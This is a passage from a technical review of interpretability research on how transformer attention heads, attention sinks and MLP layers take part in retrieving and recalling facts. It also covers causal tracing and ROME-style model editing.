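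A head's output depends on the values it reads as well as on its attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. Many of its heads give a large weight to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. They multiplied each token's weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, and by this measure the separators contributed little. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

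Direction matters as well, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

$$c_{ti} = w_{ti}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_i \rVert}{\lVert o_t \rVert}\,\cos(o_t, \tilde v_i), \qquad \tilde v_i = W_O v_i$$

Here $w_{ti}$ is the attention weight, $o_t$ is the output and $\tilde v_i$ is the value as the head writes it to the residual stream. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a single head, the contributions sum to one, as attention weights do, but some can be negative. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and their values are the single numbers −0.1 and 1. The output is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.23. The first token has most of the weight, but its contribution is −0.07/0.23, or about −0.3, so it slightly reduces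 the output. The second token's contribution is 0.3/0.23, or about 1.3.

Cunningham and Cirone tested which measure best identifies the important tokens by setting the values of selected tokens to zero in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recording how much worse the models predicted text. Zeroing the tokens with the largest contributions worsened predictions more than zeroing those with the largest attention weights, and zeroing the tokens with the smallest contributions worsened them less than zeroing those with the smallest weights. Raw attention was the worst of the four measures they compared at identifying important tokens.

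### Attention sinks

The largest mismatch is at the first token. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it receives about 71% of the attention weight on average but contributes 14% of the output, according to Cunningham and Cirone. A position that receives a large weight from many others, whether or not its content is relevant to them, is called an attention sink.

A head with a specialised job has nothing to add at most positions, but its attention weights must still sum to one. Putting most of that weight on a sink with a small value vector lets the head do almost nothing there. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Llama 2-7B whose attention patterns are varied on computer code but concentrate on the first token in Wikipedia text. The paper also proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a task in which the model should act only when a trigger appears.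 With ReLU attention, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one, a model can solve the same task without a sink.

The first token becomes a sink because of its position, whatever word it is. The causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value, while later positions get a mixture of values. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) argues that this lack of mixing in early layers contributes to the sink. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar explanation in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* and could produce sinks at any position they chose by changing the attention mask. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that a sink forms at the first position within two layers even without the special token that models usually receive at the start of a text.

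A sink's value is small but still affects the model's predictions. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the predictions got steadily worse. The values of ordinary tokens tend to point in a shared direction, so many tiny weights on irrelevant tokens add up to a drift in that direction. The sink's value points slightly the opposite way and cancels some of the drift. This may limit the kind of leakage that Raju and Netrapalli blame for errors on long tasks, though neither study tested the connection.

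Sinks can also have more than one function. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern in transformers that process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting these to zero changed little. Others had value vectors of normal length and sent the same information to many positions, and removing that information affected the model. These image models have no causal mask, so the results don't establish whether language models use sinks in the second way.

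### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built for studying attention heads, and uses it on the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool displays a head's attention patterns on a wide range of texts. It also breaks down the head's QK and OV circuits into features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that tend to have a recognisable meaning, such as "this line ends in an 'ee' sound".

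One head appears to find rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream". The features show that it copies the line break, although the attention pattern alone could suggest that it helps the model choose rhyming words. The QK circuit matches the sound at the end of the current line with a line break that followed a similar sound, and the OV circuit then promotes another line break. This is the induction circuit, but it matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens. Other heads in the model match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

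Earlier research had found another head that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, this head has two more functions. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs fall into three separate clusters, one for each function. Ablating this head to study line breaks might therefore also disrupt how the model processes dates.

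A correct description of what a head does can still be incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the attention patterns and the features had both suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999.

The broader view made the third head's behaviour look more unified. Researchers knew it as the head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, including a dialogue and a sentiment-classification task, the OV circuit always copied content from the attended position. The QK circuit matched content that earlier layers had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general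 behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text. If they are right, the head depends on earlier layers to mark the correct content and would copy a wrong option if those layers marked it instead.

The fourth head picks out the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues first noticed that it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one city was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

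The QK circuit explains this result. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the cosine is −0.47, while the cosine for a country and foreign cities is close to zero. The head therefore gives a country's own cities lower scores, which leaves more attention weight for the foreign city.

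All 185 sentences are false, and the head gives extra weight to the city that makes each one false. The experiment measured where the head attends, not what the model does with the result, so it is too early to call the head an error detector. The behaviour is also much less clear in natural text. Some of the texts that activate the head don't mention places, and others mention only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have identified part of what the head does with places.

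An attention weight shows which position a head reads from, but the information at that position may have come from another word. In one puzzling natural example, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" doesn't itself explain this, but an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With other African countries, the weight was usually higher than 0.08, but the median was only 0.27, so the contrast between countries doesn't explain all of the original weight.

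Information about a mistake could travel in the same way. A head that never attends to a false word may still pick up its content from a harmless word nearby, and the shading of the false word in that head's pattern would not show this.

These are four hand-picked heads from a single model. Luger and colleagues also examined one link between two tokens at a time, which leaves out competition between tokens. A head that attends to one kind of token when it is present, and to another kind when it isn't, would need a different analysis.

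### Scoring heads by what they write

The retrieval score misses heads that help a model infer an answer instead of copying it. Suppose a document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character has been to Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", and it would get no credit. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a method called LOCOS that measures what a head writes towards the right answer. For a head at position $t$ that reads from position $i$, the measure is

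$$\phi_{ti} = w_{ti}\; u_y \cdot (W_O v_i)$$

where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the right answer $y$. The result is the amount that this one link adds directly to the answer's logit. In an illustration in the paper, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

A head might promote "Yuki" whatever text it attends to, so LOCOS adds up $\phi$ over the passage that contains the answer and subtracts the average amount that a stretch of the same length contributes elsewhere. For example, if a 12-token passage adds 4.7 to the logit and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, the average elsewhere is about 0.23 per 12 tokens, and the head scores about 4.47 for this answer.

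Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on six models with questions that require inference from a passage. They ablated the top-ranked heads by replacing each head's query with a fixed average, so that what the head reads no longer depends on the question. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one. For Qwen3-8B, the results with 50 heads ablated were:

| Heads ablated | ROUGE-L |
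|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top heads by the older retrieval score | 0.292 |
| Top heads by attention weight, with LOCOS's comparison between passages | 0.148 |
| Top heads by LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads never lowered the result below 0.358. In four of the other five models, ablating the LOCOS heads also brought it close to zero, and in Qwen3-32B it fell to 0.077.

The third row shows that attention weights are useful here even on their own. About half the improvement over the older score came from comparing passages, which requires only the weights. On two of the six models the weights did about as well as LOCOS, and on Gemma-3-27B they did better. Including what heads write mainly made the ranking more reliable across models.

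LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so ablating them might lower that logit even if they had nothing to do with retrieval. Gema and colleagues checked this by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which also raise the answer's logit but mostly using text outside the passage. Ablating these heads hardly affected the results.

Ablating the LOCOS heads also left the models' recall from parametric memory close to normal. They could still name the country a city belongs to, answer questions about well-known people and do simple arithmetic. This fits the earlier finding that models without their retrieval heads can still answer from memory. It suggests that repeating a false statement from the prompt and recalling a learned falsehood depend on largely different heads. The test may be somewhat lenient, because the ablated heads spread their attention roughly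 evenly. The city's name in a ten-word question would still get about a tenth of the weight, while the relevant word in a document of several thousand tokens would get almost none.

LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it can miss heads that work through later layers. It also doesn't establish which individual heads matter most. When Gema and colleagues ranked the heads in Qwen3-8B by activation patching instead, only two of LOCOS's top ten remained in the top ten. They therefore interpret the top heads as a group that does the retrieval together.

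### From a pattern to a test

In a text of 3,000 tokens, a single head has about 4.5 million links between positions, and a model has hundreds of heads or more. Researchers can't test every link, so they use attention patterns to choose where to start. The link from "Knicks" to "Kidd" led to the experiment with the 185 sentences, and the strange link from "Ivory" to "a" led to the one with African countries. Researchers who choose this way will miss some important links, like the one with a weight of 0.08 in the LOCOS illustration.

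The simplest test is to change the text. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and offers the sentences with the highest attention scores as an explanation. The researchers check this explanation by removing those sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith used a similar test in the 2019 dispute, removing words in order of importance to see how soon the model's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that attention weights combined with their gradients ranked the words better than the weights alone.

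Removing a sentence can show that the model used it, but not which heads carried its content to the answer. To identify those heads, researchers have to leave the text unchanged and intervene inside the model, for example by ablating a head or blocking attention between two positions.

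## How does a model recall a fact it learned in training?

A model that has learned who owns Beats Music continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The answer isn't in the prompt, so no attention head can copy it from there. The model has to retrieve it from parametric memory and select it over everything else it has learned about Beats Music. Geva and colleagues traced this process by blocking attention between chosen positions, a method they call attention knockout.

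The researchers stopped the last position, "by", from attending to "Beats Music" by masking those tokens in the same way as the causal mask hides later positions. The other weights in the row then grow so that the row still sums to 1. If a head has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, blocking the first position changes the other two to about 0.67 and 0.33. The researchers did this to all heads in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They moved the window through the model and recorded at each depth how much the probability of the right answer changed.

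They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other earlier positions, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect came in earlier layers. Together with further experiments, this led Geva and colleagues to describe recall in three steps:

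1. At "Music", the last token of the subject, early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the residual stream.
2. Information about the relation moves from "is owned" to "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" read the vector at "Music" and extract the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

The model adds many attributes, not just the owner, because the causal mask prevents it from using later words. "Music" comes before "is owned by", so when the model processes "Music", it has no information about which attribute it will need.

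The study included only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't show what happens when recall fails. Knockout can also miss some of the information flow. Blocking attention from "by" to "Music" in the upper layers doesn't remove information that earlier layers have already moved from "Music" to "is" or "owned", and "by" can still attend to those tokens. Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

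### From a name to its attributes

To see what the vector at the subject contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and compared the 50 highest-ranked tokens with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens appeared in those paragraphs. The share was 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's embeddings before any layer had processed them. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL lowered the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

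Many of these tokens are loosely associated with the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The subject's vector can therefore contain wrong candidates before the model has processed the question.

When a name spans several tokens, the model has to combine them before it can recall a fact about the person, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Attention heads in the first two layers, 0 and 1, bring the tokens of the name together at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert the combination into a vector that encodes the sport, and a few attention heads, most importantly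 head 20 in layer 16, read the sport from that vector.

The researchers tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. When they replaced the whole process of reading out the sport with a fixed linear formula, taken from the OV circuit of head 20 and the unembedding, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They also removed the attention layers from layer 2 onwards and the text before the name. Accuracy was still 85% when the lookup stopped at layer 6, and up to 94% when it included more MLP layers. The model therefore looks up the sport when it processes the name, whether or not the prompt requires it.

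The choice of athletes may make the process look a little more reliable than it is, because the researchers kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. There were only three sports, so some of the model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses, although the 50% threshold makes that less likely.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the same step in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each model. In one prompt, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the answer was "German". They froze the vector at "Angela Merkel" after a certain layer and gave that copy to all later layers. Across prompts, the earliest layer at which they could freeze the vector and still get the correct answer averaged between layers 4 and 5 of 32 in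 Llama and around layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

They then tested which of the layers up to that point were needed for the answer, by replacing the vectors at the other layers with those for a different person, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, but 33% of those in Llama and 79% in Qwen could be recalled without at least one of the layers up to that point. For about 80% of facts in both models, the search also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, usually a longer one that ended much deeper in the network. So there is often no single layer whose failure would explain a wrong answer. It is unclear whether the models use these second sets in ordinary operation.

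The finished vector isn't always enough either. When the researchers supplied it to the later layers but left another person's vectors in the earlier ones, Llama answered 45% of prompts incorrectly and Qwen 56%. Other positions apparently take information from the subject while the lookup is still in progress. The other person's vectors may also have caused some of these errors.

### The relation arrives first

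*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used activation patching at the last position to measure the order of the later steps in four newer models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose the model is processing a prompt about the capital of France, and its vector at that position is replaced with the one from a prompt about the language of France. If the model answers "French", the patched vector determines the relation. If the vector comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the model answers "Tokyo", the vector determines the subject as well.

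In models with 28 to 36 layers, the relation took control 10 to 16 layers before the subject did, where control means that patching succeeded in more than 40% of cases. With a threshold of 50%, the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers. The relation came first in every model at every threshold tested.

A patch can also change both the subject and the kind of answer requested. When the last position of a prompt about the capital of France received a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan, the model usually answered "French" if the patch was in the middle layers and "Japanese" if it was in the late layers. In the middle layers, the last position already specifies what kind of answer to give, but the subject still comes from the original prompt. The model already has information about the subject at this stage. Patching the vector at "France" changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases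 in the early layers, while patching the last position to change the subject worked in only about 2%.

Attention heads bring information about the relation to the last position. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the separate outputs of individual heads to identify which of five relations a model was about to complete. The probe was right 90% to 91% of the time in four models, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probe used only what the heads had read from the last token of the subject, so much of the signal comes from other tokens.

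The probe identified some relations much better than others. Choosing among 16 relations for Llama-3.1-8B, it had an F1 score of 0.99 for "constellation", which links a star to its constellation, but only 0.40 for "part of". It was more precise and relied on fewer heads for relations with few possible answers. The probe shows that heads carry information about the relation, but not that the model uses this information the way the probe does.

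### Extracting the answer

For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked which token each attention layer promotes most at the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one layer most strongly promoted the model's final answer. When they blocked attention to the subject, the share fell to 30.2%. The right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than pass on that vector's strongest candidate.

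Some attention heads also store part of the fact in their own weights. In 30% of successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head's OV circuit connected a subject token directly to the attribute.

MLP layers at the last position can also produce the answer, and by the same test they did so in 31.3% of the GPT-2 XL prompts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes how this works in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The paper compares the process to a program that calls a function, get_capital(X), with "France" as the argument X.

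Head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 attend mainly to the argument, "France", and copy it to the last position, where the logit lens shows it becoming prominent at layer 9. An MLP layer strengthens some heads' outputs and weakens others, so that "France" stands out. A deep MLP layer then adds a vector that moves the prediction from "France" towards "Paris", and by layer 10 "Paris" has overtaken "France".

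In this account, attention delivers the subject before an MLP layer finds the answer, whereas in the three-step account the MLP layers work first and attention extracts the result. Both processes can occur in the same model, and even in the same head. When Lv and colleagues applied the OV circuit of head 8 to the bare embeddings of countries, the outputs included some correct capitals, so this head does part of the lookup while passing on the subject.

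They also found that, in every model and task they examined, the final layer lowers the probability of correct answers by shifting the prediction towards common words. They suggest that this shift helps the model avoid the heavy training penalty for confident mistakes.

### Answers as sums

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked at how the contributions of different components combine. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so apart from normalisation, the logit of a token $y$ is a sum:

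$$\text{logit}(y) = u_y \cdot x^0 + \sum_{h} u_y \cdot o_h + \sum_{\ell} u_y \cdot m^{\ell}$$

Here $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of $y$, $x^0$ is the embedding at the last position, $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP layer in layer $\ell$. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so the researchers can separate what the head contributes by attending to the subject from what it contributes by attending to the relation.

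They studied 106 prompts, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. For "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component raise the logit of "Italy":

- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads read both and make both kinds of contribution.
- MLP layers at the last position also promote many countries.

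A head counts as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer comes from the subject as from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse is true. The tenfold cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

"Italy" ranks first because it is the only token that all four promote. The runners-up show the separate contributions. In Pythia-2.8B, the second-ranked token for this prompt was "Albania", a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and the third was "Rome", the city where the Colosseum stands.

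Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a program that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 point if the number is even, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracts 1.5 in every case. So 12 gets 0.5 and passes, while 8 and 9 each get −0.5 and fail. Neither rule is enough on its own, and the program never checks directly for divisibility by 6.

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving out several components that lowered it. The researchers then removed each kind of component's direct contribution to the logits. For the relation "is in the country of", with seven subjects, the average losses correspond to these probabilities for the right answer:

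| Direct contribution removed | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| MLP layers | 21% |
| Subject heads | 17% |
| Mixed heads | 9% |
| Relation heads | 2% |

The balance varies with the relation. For the sport an athlete plays, removing the subject heads made little difference.

Some subject heads also promote irrelevant attributes, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", because they extract the same attributes from a subject whatever relation the prompt specifies. This fits the finding that the model looks up an athlete's sport from the name alone. Head 20 in layer 16, which reads out the sport in the Google DeepMind study, is one of these subject heads. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few cases in which the relation changed a subject head's attention in an interpretable way.

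Recall seems to be more complicated in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, a relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the words of the relation. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the athlete's name, the head promoted the same list of sports for every athlete. Without the block, information about the athlete had already moved to the word "sport", where the head read it.

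*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers can recall facts by summing the outputs of two heads. One head promotes every attribute of the right type, and the other filters out those that don't belong to the subject. The proof covers simplified sequences in which a special token indicates the relation. It establishes that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training produces it.

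In newer models, the relation influences which heads attend to the subject. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They identified the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when they swapped the relation, compared with when they swapped the year. Removing only what these heads carried from the subject to the last position changed the top prediction in 52% to 67% of the prompts that the model had answered correctly. Doing the same for random heads with contributions of similar size changed it in 8% to 12%. This selectivity could reduce misfires, but the study did not measure them.

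The contributions still add up in these models. The year affects the answer by two routes. The subject's vector can reflect the year, which comes before the subject, and the last position can also attend to the year directly. Niwa and colleagues opened each route alone and measured how much it favoured the right team over a team from another year. The sum of the two effects was within about 7% of the effect with both routes open.

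### A wrong answer from a correct prompt

Adding partial contributions works well when they agree on one token, but the addition includes no separate step to check whether the highest-scoring token is true. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found one head that extracts "USA" from the vector for Michael Jordan and another that extracts "Jordan", the country. For the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, one country head's strongest outputs were "Swedish" and "Sweden", ahead of "Danish".

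Suppose a prompt asks which country a person named Jordan is from, and the right answer is "USA". The numbers in this table are invented:

| Contribution to the logit | "USA" | "Jordan" | "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation heads and MLP layers | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Heads that read facts about the person | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A head that reads the surname as a country | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 7.5 | 4 |

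If these are the only candidates, the softmax gives "USA" a probability of 81% and "Jordan" 18%. If the person is instead a less famous player, the model may have learned so little about them that the second row adds only 0.5 instead of 4. The totals then become 5.5, 7.5 and 0.5, and "Jordan" gets 88%. The prompt contains no mistake, and the surname head contributes the same amount as before. The wrong answer now gets a higher probability than the right one did, because a lead of 2 points gives the same probability whether it comes from good evidence or from a lack of competing evidence.

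Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, studied errors that Llama-2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J made on correct prompts. They used the logit lens to check whether the MLP layers had promoted the right answer at the subject. They classified an error as weak enrichment if the right answer never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary, and as failed extraction if it did. Failed extraction accounted for 78% of the errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J.

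The top 1% is a generous standard, since it includes 320 tokens in Llama-2, but the researchers also found a causal difference between the two kinds of error. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the cases where the model then favoured the right answer over its original one, and patched components between the original and noisy runs. Early MLP layers mattered most for the errors they had classified as weak enrichment, and upper attention layers for those they had classified as failed extraction.

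In both groups, the subject's embedding was on average more similar to the wrong answer's embedding than to the right answer's. For failed extraction, the scores were 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one. For weak enrichment, they were 0.81 and 0.47. This resembles the invented example, in which a strong association with the subject outweighs the requested fact.

The probabilities were usually less lopsided than in the example, though. The average entropy of the predictions was 4.54 for weak enrichment and 4.76 for failed extraction, which is at least as much uncertainty as an even choice among 23 tokens. The paper's text says that the model was less certain in cases of weak enrichment, but the average entropy was slightly lower in those cases, which suggests it was more certain. A user wouldn't notice this uncertainty, because the software prints the chosen word the same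 way whether its probability was 10% or 90%.

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) gives MLP layers a larger role in errors about facts that a model can recall. In these errors, MLP layers gradually promote a wrong token over the right one. Both accounts describe a competition between candidates but differ on which component determines the outcome.

Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on how the prompt is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly in an equivalent form. The term comes from a trick question for people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many answer "two" although they know it was Noah, because associations with the ark and the animals are enough to produce the usual answer.

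Models that learn "A is B" in training often can't complete "B is" with A, a limitation called the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues say the additive mechanism partly explains this, though they describe their evidence as indirect. MLP layers add information to the vector for A, and attention heads extract B from it. Training on "A is B" strengthens this route but not one from B to A.

Attention takes part in all of these processes, but a model without attention can also fail to recall facts. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared Pythia with Mamba, which has state-space layers instead of attention. Both models had 2.8 billion parameters and the same training data. Each answered only three of 200 questions about obscure facts correctly, and both gave false answers to 182 of the questions. With scores this low, the test couldn't detect a small effect of attention on recall.

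## Which parts of the network store facts?

In the standard view, MLP layers store facts and attention retrieves them. The three-step account of recall mostly fits this view, although some attention heads also store part of a fact in their own weights. If the standard view is right, a falsehood learned in training would be stored mainly in MLP layers, and attention would only retrieve it.

Much of the evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which used a form of activation patching called causal tracing.

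### Causal tracing

The method runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
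3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activity of one component at one token.

The component's indirect effect is the rise in the probability of the right answer between the second run and the third:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

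A restored vector may help only because later components process it further. To find out which components matter, Meng and colleagues restored the vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted state, a step called severing. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. The information in the low layers therefore needs processing by the middle MLP layers to be useful. Severing the attention layers did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

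### MLP layers as key-value memories

Meng and colleagues built on a 2021 proposal by Geva and others that MLP layers work as key-value memories. The first matrix of the layer and its nonlinear function turn the subject's vector into a key $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which adds information about the subject to the residual stream. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.)

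If facts are stored this way, changing $W$ should change them. To give the subject with key $k_*$ a new value $v_*$, Meng and colleagues compute

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Other subjects change only as far as their keys overlap with $k_*$. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. In practice, $C^{-1}$ limits the damage to keys that are common in ordinary text.

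This method is called ROME (rank-one model editing). On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time after an edit. Meng and colleagues took such results as evidence that middle MLP layers store facts, and conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Locating a fact and changing it

If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. Tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Yet ROME at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. At that layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13,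 and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME averaged above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. The researchers even designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

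Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Editing one layer could then override what several others contribute. They still think tracing can show where a model's vectors carry a fact, but not where to edit.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) compared the best possible edits at different places in a model. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Probes had identified 16 heads as encoding truthfulness, and optimised edits to those heads worked about as well as optimised edits to all the heads. But edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did editing a single head, for five of the 24 heads tested. Truthfulness is a broad tendency rather than a single fact, so the result may not carry over to facts. It does show that a successful edit is weak evidence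 that the behaviour came from the edited part.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied to Hase and colleagues that the method of locating a fact matters. They confirmed that edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model. They instead looked for the MLP layers that perform the lookup. For athletes, these were the layers where a probe became sharply more accurate at reading the athlete's sport from the model's vectors.

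In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues trained only the selected components until the model assigned the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the model on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned when causal tracing had guided the edit, compared with only about 20% when the edit was to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues think the other edits mainly changed how the model extracts the answer and left the original fact available to other routes.

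So location can affect how thoroughly an edit replaces a fact, even if it hardly affects whether the new answer appears. The relearning result covers only this task. In the others, the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers had edited.

### Early attention in Qwen models

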